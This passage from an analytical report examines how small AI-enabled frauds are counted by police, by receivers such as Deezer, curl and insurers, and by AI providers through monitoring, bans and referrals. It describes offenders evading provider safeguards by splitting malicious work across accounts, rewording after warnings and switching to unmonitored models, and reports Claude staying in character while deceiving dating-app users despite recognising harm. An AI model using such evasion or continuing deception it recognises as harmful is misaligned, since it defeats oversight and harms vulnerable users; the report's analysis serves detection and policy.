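Pooling cases already gets results when police manage it. One City of London Police investigation into investment fraud produced 1,199 outcomes in September 2025, nearly half of the positive fraud outcomes in England and Wales that quarter. Police count outcomes by offence, so one investigation of many linked frauds can greatly improve a force's figures. This gives chief constables an incentive to take on diffuse misuse, provided that the Bureau hands them a case with the links already made.

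Responsibility is harder to pool. Inspectors in 2018 heard of large frauds "bouncing around" between agencies that did not take them on. If the operator's 3,000 victims were spread evenly over the 43 local forces of England and Wales, each force would have about 70. The operator's local force would pay for the whole investigation, while nearly all the benefit would go to people elsewhere. The government plans to transfer overall responsibility for fraud to a new National Police Service, which would remove that objection. But the service's National Fraud Squad is meant for the most serious offenders, so the boot shops would still need to qualify as serious.

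The Bureau's score already gives more weight to cases that gather reports quickly. If it gave similar weight to the total number of linked victims over a year, slow operators would also move up the list.

Civil claims suit a different set of small frauds, those in which the victim knows the offender's name and address. The Home Office describes an online retailer that won 590 claims against customers who had cheated it over returned goods. Defendants in 438 of the cases had paid £271,000, or about £620 each. A retailer could use the same method against a customer who sends an AI-generated photograph of a cracked plate to claim a refund. The method would not work against someone known only as the owner of a website.

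Police can look for anonymous operators by tracing their equipment, without waiting for a victim to report a loss, so the low reporting rate for small frauds matters much less. In 2025 investigators traced six British handsets that they believed were running bulk scam-message campaigns, and planned to act against them that November. The government also wants a national scheme by early 2028 for tracing fraudulent calls and texts to their source.

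The benefit of disrupting fraud is difficult to judge. Police recorded 3,515 fraud disruptions in one quarter of 2025, but classed 3,309 of them as minor and 33 as major. The most common type was specialist advice, followed by referrals of vulnerable adults for support. A review of all serious and organised crime work found that regions and forces regularly recorded their effort rather than its impact. A better measure would be how long an operator takes to reopen after losing a bank account or a phone line, and what the replacement costs.

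## Records of those who receive the fakes

Many small fakes never reach the police because the receiver deletes them, rejects them or absorbs the cost. Some receivers count the fakes they catch, and their counts include misuse that victim surveys miss, such as a song made for bots to play or a college application from a student who does not exist. These counts have weaknesses, because AI-detection software makes mistakes and several of the companies that publish figures sell protection against what they count.

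### Songs for bots

In music streaming, fraudsters deliberately split one large fraud into many small ones. Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload a song and have bots listen to it. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and play each one repeatedly, but an unknown song with millions of plays is easy to spot. Now they generate millions of songs and play each a few thousand times, which earns royalties without drawing attention to any one song. This is like Wall's million £1 thefts, except that the fraudsters are avoiding detection by a music company's software instead of the police.

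The French music streaming service Deezer began counting fully AI-generated uploads in January 2025, when it introduced software to detect them. It found 10,000 a day that month and 50,000 a day by November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). By April 2026 the figure was almost 75,000, or 44 per cent of new music, as TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports. The daily counts and published shares suggest that other uploads stayed at about 95,000 a day between November and April, so the AI tracks added to ordinary music rather than replacing it.

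Hardly anyone listens to AI tracks on Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that they account for 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and that Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its catalogue. Deezer's defences probably explain part of the difference. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the company took AI songs out of its playlists to see how many people would still choose to play them. This stopped listeners from coming across the songs there by chance, but it didn't stop bots, which can play songs without using playlists.

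Together, these shares imply that AI songs account for between a tenth and a third of Deezer's fraudulent plays. The rest go to songs that its software does not recognise as AI-generated. Some of those may be AI songs that the software missed, but bots were playing human music for money long before AI songs appeared. The number of uploads is a poor guide to how much AI has added to the fraud.

Deezer pays no royalties on plays it judges fraudulent, which protects the other musicians who would have shared that money. The ban from playlists is less targeted because it also applies to a musician who made a song with AI and has never used a bot.

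### Who wrote the spam

In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants mistook AI-written text for human writing 77 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need software to count AI-written emails, and they need to know how often it is wrong.

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to identify AI-written text in unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those that the detection software flagged as AI-written was a false alarm. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI had written 51 per cent of the spam but only 14 per cent of the emails in "business email compromise", a fraud in which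 someone impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a large payment.

That gap fits the theory that AI is most useful where each message is worth little. But a two-line request for a bank transfer also gives the software less text to analyze, which could explain some of the gap. The check is also limited because it measures false alarms on emails from 2022, and people's writing may have changed since, partly because they read so much chatbot text.

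The AI-written emails were more formal than those written by humans and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of one another. Spammers seem to have used AI mainly to improve their wording, not to change their tactics.

Other companies' figures are hard to reconcile with Barracuda's. Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, found signs of AI in fewer than 5 per cent of phishing emails for the first 11 months of 2025, then in 56 per cent in December and 40 per cent in January 2026, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*. One of these signs was descriptive comments left in an email's code, which an offender can delete. The sudden jump may come from a few large campaigns that used the same tool. KnowBe4, another training company, called 86 per cent of phishing attacks "AI-driven" (Mitchell,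 2026, *KnowBe4 finds 86% of phishing attacks now AI-driven*), a label that could cover much more than the writing of the message.

While the AI share was apparently rising, the total barely changed. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, counts the websites that phishing messages lead to. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025* gives totals of 3.76 million for 2024 and 3.8 million for 2025. A later APWG report gives 1.07 million for the second quarter of 2026, about 5 per cent below the same quarter a year earlier, although June was the busiest month since April 2023. If easier writing had made many more frauds worth attempting, the number of sites should have grown faster. The count is incomplete because some email systems stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group, and it excludes frauds that need no website.

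Text messages are harder still to classify. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which used Reddit data to study scam messages, found that more than 95 per cent of them resembled one another in meaning but not in sentence structure. A filter that looks for repeated wording would miss most of them. The researchers could not tell which messages people had written, so they could not estimate AI's share.

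### Students who do not exist

Fraudsters enrol "ghost students" in California's community colleges, which offer cheap public courses, many of them online. They apply under stolen or invented identities and stay enrolled just long enough to collect financial aid. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) reports that the colleges' central office found 31 per cent of applications in 2024 to be fraudulent and blocked them. The office put the loss at $13 million between March 2024 and March 2025, though campaigners suspect it was much more. In one class of 40 at a Los Angeles college, only 16 students were real.

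This count covers fake people and has no separate figure for AI. Fortune (2025) describes chatbots that join online classes for fraudsters, and a chatbot would help with the coursework. But a fraudster doesn't need a chatbot to fill in a form with a stolen name.

The share of applications that detection software flagged ranged from 7.6 per cent of 320,487 in the Santa Barbara district to 65.3 per cent of 7,129 in Lassen, according to a second Fortune article (2025). The same error rate would wrongly flag far more honest applicants in Santa Barbara. Suppose the software catches every fake but also flags 2 per cent of honest applicants, a figure invented for this example. In Santa Barbara, about 6,000 of the 24,485 flagged applicants, or one in four, would then be real people, compared with about 50 of 4,652 in Lassen.

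The losses have since fallen by about 70 per cent. Fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid between January and March 2025, but just under $1.5 million and about $330,000 in spring 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). An official credited better filtering and new software. There were no colleges without the new checks to compare, and the two periods may not match exactly, but the fall is large. Even in the worst months, fraudsters received less than 1 per cent of the aid. Since April 2026 the federal government has also screened every applicant for student aid in real time, California Globe reports.

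A college can do this because it pays out the money itself and can ask for proof of identity first, whereas the victims of a fake boot shop have already paid by the time anyone looks. The college's losses don't include a good part of the harm. Fortune describes a woman who discovered a loan of more than $9,000 in her name for a college course someone else had signed up for. Ghost students also fill places in classes, so real students can't get in.

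### Photographs of damage

Insurers are sure that AI-altered evidence is increasing, but they have published very little data to prove it. Aviva, a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). Some included AI-generated car accidents or altered documents, but the total covers suspected fraud of every kind, and Aviva's recent acquisition of brands from another insurer, Direct Line, may have increased it. The reinsurer Gen Re estimated that American insurance frauds "enhanced" by AI rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race*. Without the method behind this estimate, nobody can tell how much of the rise is real.

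Verisk, which sells data and fraud detection to insurers, surveyed consumers and insurers. Verisk (2026) reports that 36 per cent of consumers would consider digitally altering an image or document for a claim, though people who would consider it may not do it. Of the insurers, 98 per cent said AI tools were increasing digital fraud, but only 32 per cent were very confident that they could spot a deepfake (Carrier Management, 2026). The survey measures insurers' opinions, and insurers who cannot reliably recognise these images cannot reliably count them either.

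The law firm Debevoise lists defences against fake images in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026). An insurer can ask for several photographs from different angles with a familiar object for scale, or for the original image files. An employee can make a video call and tell the customer where to point the camera, or visit the site. Debevoise warns insurers not to delay or refuse honest claims in the process.

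Whether a claim is worth checking depends on its size. If a video call costs £15 of an employee's time, an insurer will make one before paying £12,000 for a car. A shop that receives a photograph of a cracked £12 plate loses less by sending the refund than by making the call. The shop's enforcement threshold is therefore the cost of the check, and a customer whose claims stay below it can cheat many shops in turn.

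### What a false bug report costs

Few receivers have published both what it takes to check a fake and what they did about the problem, but the curl project has done so in unusual detail. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws, mostly with money from an outside fund. By January 2026 it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each.

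In 2025 the curl project received many reports of flaws that did not exist. People had given some of curl's code to a chatbot and passed on whatever it produced. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July about 20 per cent of the year's reports were obviously AI-written. This figure is an informed guess, because the team judged the reports by their style and invented details. Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, so some were careless rather than dishonest, but the team still had to check their reports.

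A false report takes its sender a few minutes. At curl, each one took three or four members of the seven-person team half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. Eight such reports arrived in one week in July 2025.

Bad reports were not new. Of the first 415 reports under the paid scheme, 66 per cent described neither a security flaw nor an ordinary bug, but these had been quick to dismiss. Chatbots made bad reports longer and more plausible. In December 2023 Stenberg read the same code three times looking for a flaw described in a neat, well-written report, and closed the case only after an afternoon of questions.

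The share of reports that described real flaws fell from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to below 5 per cent in 2025. If every report takes the same time to check, the time the team spent for each real flaw rose from 10–80 hours to at least 30–240 hours.

According to LWN, a news site about free software, the project tried simpler defences first. Stenberg asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little.

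People also kept suggesting an entry fee, and the arithmetic supports the idea. If curl charged $20 and refunded it for real flaws, a skilled researcher who is right one time in seven could expect about $164 in rewards and $17 in lost fees per report. Someone who submits chatbot output and is right one time in a thousand could expect $1.15 in rewards and lose almost the full $20. Stenberg rejected the idea because charging people in many countries is complicated, refund disputes would create more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

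Instead the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. On the same invented odds, this cost the skilled researcher $164 a report and the careless sender about a dollar. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the attraction. However, other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no such increase in 2025, so money can't be the whole explanation.

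The false reports did nearly stop, though perhaps not because the rewards ended. Since March 2026 reports have arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16 per cent have described real flaws, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Maintainers of more than twenty other projects reported the same trend in an informal poll. This suggests that better AI tools did more than the end of the rewards to stop the false reports.

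Accurate reports also take time to handle. The curl team closed its reporting channel for all of July 2026 to recover. Nothing went visibly wrong, but Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release planned for October had to fix 22 flaws, one of them serious.

In November, at the curl project's request, a scanning service run by Anthropic checked its code and sent it a single email listing 45 of what it reported as security flaws. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that five were real flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A count of AI-written reports would include all 45, although 41 identified something that needed fixing.

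The team entered all 45 in curl's public list of issues. Since 26 October it has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws there, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This spreads the work among more volunteers, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw some weeks before most users have the corrected version. Stenberg acknowledges this drawback and could find no way to avoid it.

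## AI providers' records: monitoring, bans and referrals

The curl team could judge a false bug report only by reading it, while the company whose chatbot wrote the report also had the user's request and perhaps a hundred similar ones from the same account. AI providers therefore hold better evidence of small-scale misuse than the people who receive the fakes. They publish very little of it, mostly totals of bans and legal requests and descriptions of a few investigations.

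### From a flag to a ban

Abuse monitoring starts during the conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, are versions of Claude. Staff instruct or train each one to recognise a particular type of violation, and several can check the same conversation at once. For images, the company also uses hash-matching, in which software turns each uploaded picture into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known child abuse images. Hash-matching can't help much with fraud, because a chatbot words its sales pitch differently for every customer, so a classifier is needed to assess the meaning of the text.

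Users can also report content, with mixed results. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form from an account in the name of a 13-year-old Irish girl. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned advice on self-harm and eating disorders. Few fraud victims could use such a form, because they would have to know which company's chatbot had produced the message they received.

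Flagged conversations may then go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination. When the company chooses a penalty, it considers how severe the violation is and whether there were earlier ones, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). An OpenAI help page describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical response, with bans for "egregious behavior" in very few cases. Another lists spam and phishing among the reasons for a warning, and OpenAI may close the account if the violations continue.

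Warnings are fair to honest customers who break a rule by accident, but a fraudster who receives one learns that the filter has flagged something and can reword the instructions and carry on.

A banned user can appeal. A few cases go to investigators, who try to find out who is behind the account and what else they are doing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources for such cases: the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. After banning the accounts, the investigators use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and may share it with other companies or governments. Providers refer users to the police far less often than they ban them.

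### What providers keep and what they never see

Reviewers can read an old conversation only if the provider has kept it. The hypothetical boot-shop operator held 20,000 conversations over six months. If the provider deleted conversations after a month, reviewers could never see more than about a sixth of them at any time. The provider could instead keep a short summary or a list of past flags, which would intrude less on customers' privacy but might omit the detail that connects two shops.

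Police depend on the same records. An American agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal order, as Anthropic explains in a report on government requests. The request covers only data the company still has, so if a victim reports the fraud after two months and a detective takes up the case a month later, the early conversations may already be gone.

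Some customers, such as hospitals that need to protect patients' records, have good reasons to want less monitoring. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers who meet extra conditions apply for modified abuse monitoring. It warns that detection may be less accurate if no human reviews the flags. An operator of fake shops would probably not qualify, but could perhaps buy access through a firm that does.

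Misuse may look innocent even in complete records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be part of a crime or of ordinary work. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in a user's behaviour, but offenders can make these patterns harder to find. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an Iranian hacker used free accounts under 16 separate organisations and broke the work into harmless-looking web-design jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently on the fragments. A fake boot shop's activity is already split up, because each customer's questions arrive as a separate, harmless conversation.

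Providers also cannot see the parts of a job that someone does with another company's model. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that offenders may use different models at different stages.

Downloaded models, which no provider monitors, can also take over from a monitored one. Anthropic's report describes a consultant who used Claude to write software for a mass-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models at the customer's premises. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept working. A small-scale fraudster could similarly use a commercial chatbot to design fake shop websites and a downloaded model to talk to customers. The provider would then have records only of someone building many shop websites.

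### Eleven million bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table compares this with its earlier half-yearly figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
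| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures can include more than misuse. When Anthropic (2025) published the figure for late 2024, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. It used the same wording for early 2025. With the figures for late 2025, it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The late 2025 total could therefore include both a scammer and a student who used Claude from an unsupported country to revise for an exam. The September 2026 threat report describes 16 accounts linked to Iranian security agencies that broke both the rules on surveillance and the rules on location.

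The change of wording can't explain the jump in 2026, because the wording changed six months earlier. Anthropic had more customers by then, and it may also have improved its detection or faced a wave of accounts created in bulk. It gives no breakdown by reason, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

For small frauds, the breakdown would matter far more than the published total, which is consistent with very different numbers of victims. If one ban in a thousand concerned a business like the invented boot shop, there would be 11,400 such operators, and at 3,000 victims each they would have cheated about 34 million people. If it were one in a million, there would be 11 operators and about 34,000 victims.

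Anthropic has produced better evidence on hacking, in a study that summarised the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A similar study of accounts banned for fraud could report how many conversations each one held, how many shops or personas it ran and how much money it asked for. The amounts requested would help show whether £40 frauds are common.

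Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In early 2026, 42,000 appeals succeeded, or one for every 270 bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as those that were, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably between these two figures, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, though many of them may have just switched to another chatbot. Some appeals will also concern bans from the previous period.

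The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans more than tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5 per cent. Either the bans became less accurate as their number grew, or Anthropic's staff became more willing to reverse them.

### Requests from governments

In the second half of 2025, governments made 22 requests to Anthropic for user data. Two sought the content of conversations from eight accounts, and 20 sought details such as names and email addresses from 55 accounts, for a total of 63 accounts if none appears in both categories. Anthropic handed over data in response to nine of the requests. Governments also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts, and made no emergency requests.

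In the same six months, OpenAI received 309 requests and disclosed data from 392 accounts. These figures are not quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts the accounts that governments asked about and OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed. OpenAI also has far more users. Requests to OpenAI rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to the 794 that its *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026.

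Investigators seem to be learning that chatbot records are useful, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of requests that concern fraud. Those that do will mostly come from cases that detectives have already taken up. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI discloses users' data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. A police officer who is merely curious about a shop meets neither condition. The officer needs an open investigation and some detail that leads to the account, and few £40 frauds reach that stage. Anthropic's 63 accounts therefore reflect how seldom governments asked, and are almost no guide to how many offenders used Claude.

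### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft count

OpenAI's transparency page doesn't give a total for banned accounts. The company publishes data on its moderation in the European Union, as EU law requires, but the data count actions rather than accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, and that OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspensions. The suspension figures therefore overstate how many people were shut out of ChatGPT. OpenAI also cautions that the data may not be comparable with those of other services.

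Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the company's largest platforms and its search engine but not its Gemini chatbot. Microsoft's documentation explains how the company monitors customers but gives no figures for how many it catches. Of these documents, only Anthropic's give a worldwide total of bans, and that total combines people banned for fraud with people banned because of the country they were in.

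### The cases that companies publish

Providers also publish detailed accounts of misuse that they have stopped. These are the best public evidence of how offenders work, but the companies choose unusual cases. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. They include Russian spies, a rocket workshop in Yemen and a network of fake dating apps. Its August 2025 report, which covers a romance-scam bot among other things, presented the work of a team that looks for "sophisticated" cases (Anthropic, 2025). A set of thirty fake boot shops is neither novel nor sophisticated, so the absence of such cases from these reports is not evidence that they are rare.

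OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) is unusually informative about fraud. It describes a group that probably worked in or near Poipet, a Cambodian town with a reputation for scam compounds. The group's members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers to collect fake fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, forge passports and legal notices, and draft announcements to their own staff.

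The scammers' messages suggested they had been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses and does not know the total. On this evidence, the group used AI for fairly large frauds against a modest number of people, as theory would predict for a syndicate with plenty of workers. But this is only one group, and investigators are more likely to notice a compound running many accounts than a person working alone.

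WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead. OpenAI had found an earlier Cambodian group partly because the group sent a scam text to one of OpenAI's investigators (OpenAI, *Scam operations*, 2025). OpenAI's filters may well have flagged some of these accounts too. Still, both discoveries relied on somebody who saw the messages arrive, which is a poor sign for detecting frauds that give each victim little to complain about.

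Some published cases come closer to diffuse misuse. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's February report, describes a dating scam targeting Indonesian men that probably had hundreds of victims a month. At that rate it would have several thousand victims a year, as many as in the invented boot-shop case.

OpenAI's 2025 report also gives a rare estimate of frequency: people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to run them, and they do so millions of times a month. This is encouraging, since it shows that chatbots also help potential victims, but it is a poor guide to the harm scammers cause. A person who asks whether a suspicious text is a scam is easy to count, while a scammer who asks for a translation may look like any other user. One translated message can also go to thousands of people. The estimate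 is consistent with either many small frauds or hardly any.

The same report found that most scammers used ChatGPT for simple tasks within their existing methods. One group had it write a lively chat among half a dozen investors, translated from Chinese in a single block, so that a newcomer to the chat would think everyone else was making money. That used to take several people with good English. This saved labour, but these were still investment scams, which presumably aimed to take more than £40 from a victim.

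### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

The best-known case of a provider deciding not to refer a user involved violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. According to O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI had banned the attacker in June 2025 without telling the police. An automated system found the account, and human reviewers then decided that the user had broken the rules but that the case should not be referred.

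OpenAI has since adopted a looser test. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date if they think there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health specialists help with hard cases.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February dated the change to "several months ago", so the new rules may have been in force before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date. If the new rules did come first, a second look at accounts that reviewers had already banned might have led to a warning in time. When a company lowers its threshold, old cases involving violent threats that fell just short of the previous one would be worth reviewing again.

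Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the company's failure to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, DW reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had already argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds and asked for a national minimum. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The company would not give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

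No law had required OpenAI to call. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites Canadian and American statutes that allow, but do not require, companies to disclose personal information in an emergency.

AI companies now seem readier to report users to the police. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened to shoot up the local sheriff's office and later mentioned a new gun. She now faces a felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) adds that human reviewers had picked out the conversation. Markus Brinsa, a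 businessman who writes about chatbots, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic made two referrals in six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

Loosening the test for violence does not bring fraud within it, because even a fraudster who wrote "I will take £40 from 3,000 people by Friday" would not be threatening anyone's life.

Fraud cases do reach the authorities by another route. After banning the Poipet accounts, OpenAI shared "relevant indicators" (technical signs that help others recognise the group) with industry partners and authorities. Anthropic does the same where it thinks it appropriate. But this route starts with investigators who look for notable cases. An ordinary swindler who takes small sums from a few thousand people isn't notable enough for them, or harmful enough for the emergency route.

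### Child abuse images

American law gives providers no such discretion over child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains that companies must report apparent child exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, runs the CyberTipline, reviews the reports and forwards them to the police. Because the duty depends on the type of material, a single image is enough to require a report.

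In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports. Matches with known images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new ones produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers, and the published categories do not account for the remaining 250 or so. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period, or roughly 63,000 a quarter, compared with just over 200 police referrals in the following quarter.

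OpenAI notes that its totals include follow-up reports and that it may report the same user or image more than once. Anthropic's earlier figures, 613 for early 2025 and 5,005 for late 2025, counted pieces of content. Some of the rise must come from broader detection, because the company added classifiers to its hash-matching between the two periods.

Still, the system shows that providers can report small cases in large numbers if the law requires it and somebody is ready to receive the reports. It would be hard to copy for fraud. An abuse image is illegal in itself, so a provider needn't know what the user did with it, and a hash match is rarely wrong. But a description of boots for sale is illegal only if the seller has no boots, which the provider can't check.

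### Whether providers should refer more cases

Pressure for wider reporting comes mostly from violent crimes. In December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to stop people from planning gun violence with chatbots (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). A company that took the same approach to fraud would have to read far more of its customers' conversations to prevent much smaller harms.

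Some people in the provider's records would need protection from the police as much as from the fraudsters. Workers in the Poipet network wrote about detention and attempts to escape, and about whether trafficked people could face prosecution for scams they were forced to run. If users expected the provider to report such questions, those workers would have one fewer place to ask them, as would someone who has begun to suspect that their easy job passing on payments makes them a money mule.

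Wrongful reports are a serious danger because so many innocent people discuss fraud with chatbots. If people do use ChatGPT to check scams three times as often as others use it to run them, a filter that flagged every conversation about a scam would be wrong three times out of four. A better classifier would make far fewer mistakes, but Anthropic's human reviewers still reversed one in nine of the bans that users appealed. A provider can easily restore an account, but someone whom the police have questioned about fraud may have a harder time explaining it to an employer.

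The name on the account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's September report describes a group of hackers who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the provider had referred the account holder to the police, detectives would have started with the company that had just lost its data.

Referrals would also add to fraud officers' workload. Suppose that providers referred a hypothetical 50,000 British accounts a year for suspected fraud, and that nine in ten referrals were right. Each of Britain's roughly 1,000 specialist fraud officers would receive 50 more cases a year, five of them about innocent people.

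The best argument for referring small frauds is that a provider's report could save police work. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau has to guess which reports about the boot shops belong together, while the provider can see that the shops' text all came from one account.

When an AI provider's staff ban an account for fraud, they could send the Bureau only the names and web addresses of the shops and any bank details that the chatbot gave to customers. The Bureau would keep the list and open a case only if victims had reported several of the shops. Police would still need a warrant to read the conversations. An innocent account holder would be unlikely to match several reports from people who had lost money, and officers would not have to look at accounts that matched no reports.

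This would still give the police information about customers whom nobody has accused, and lawmakers would have to decide whether companies may do it, since the emergency exceptions are unlikely to cover a fraud like the boot shop. It would also fail if the operator had used a downloaded model or kept the bank details out of the chat. But in the boot-shop case, the provider's list could let the Bureau link the 60 or so reports it might expect as one fraud, with enough known victims to count as serious by the Police Foundation's measure.

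## Detecting misuse across accounts

An AI provider can send the police a list of fake boot shops only if its staff have noticed that the shops are fake. A single chat about boot sizes would not reveal that, so staff or software must compare conversations, often across accounts.

### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

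The studio aimed the apps at Americans. Claude ran about three in four of the profiles customers saw. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls. Customers had an allowance of messages and bought more with in-app coins. Anthropic gives no figure for what they spent. Selling messages in small amounts looks like diffuse misuse, but a lonely customer could easily spend far more than £40.

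The studio deceived customers in its advertising, which was not part of the chat, so no single exchange revealed the deception. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, where customers knowingly flirt with a fictional character. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm, but Claude stayed in character. In some of these, the customer mentioned a serious illness.

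The studio's developer documents were better evidence of fraud than the number of personas, since an honest companion app may also run thousands of them. The documents described a feature that switched on only while app stores were reviewing an app, which an honest company has little use for. The evidence of fraud was in the advertising and the code, so checking only the chats would have missed it.

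### Signals that connect accounts

The studio used multiple accounts, and Anthropic banned many throwaway organisations as well as accounts belonging to the studio's employees. To treat such accounts as one customer, a provider has to link them, as police link victims' reports.

The simplest way to link two accounts is through something they share, such as a payment card, a device or a network address. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a provider can follow a user over time only if the user keeps a stable identity, and that stricter identity or payment checks make throwaway accounts more expensive.

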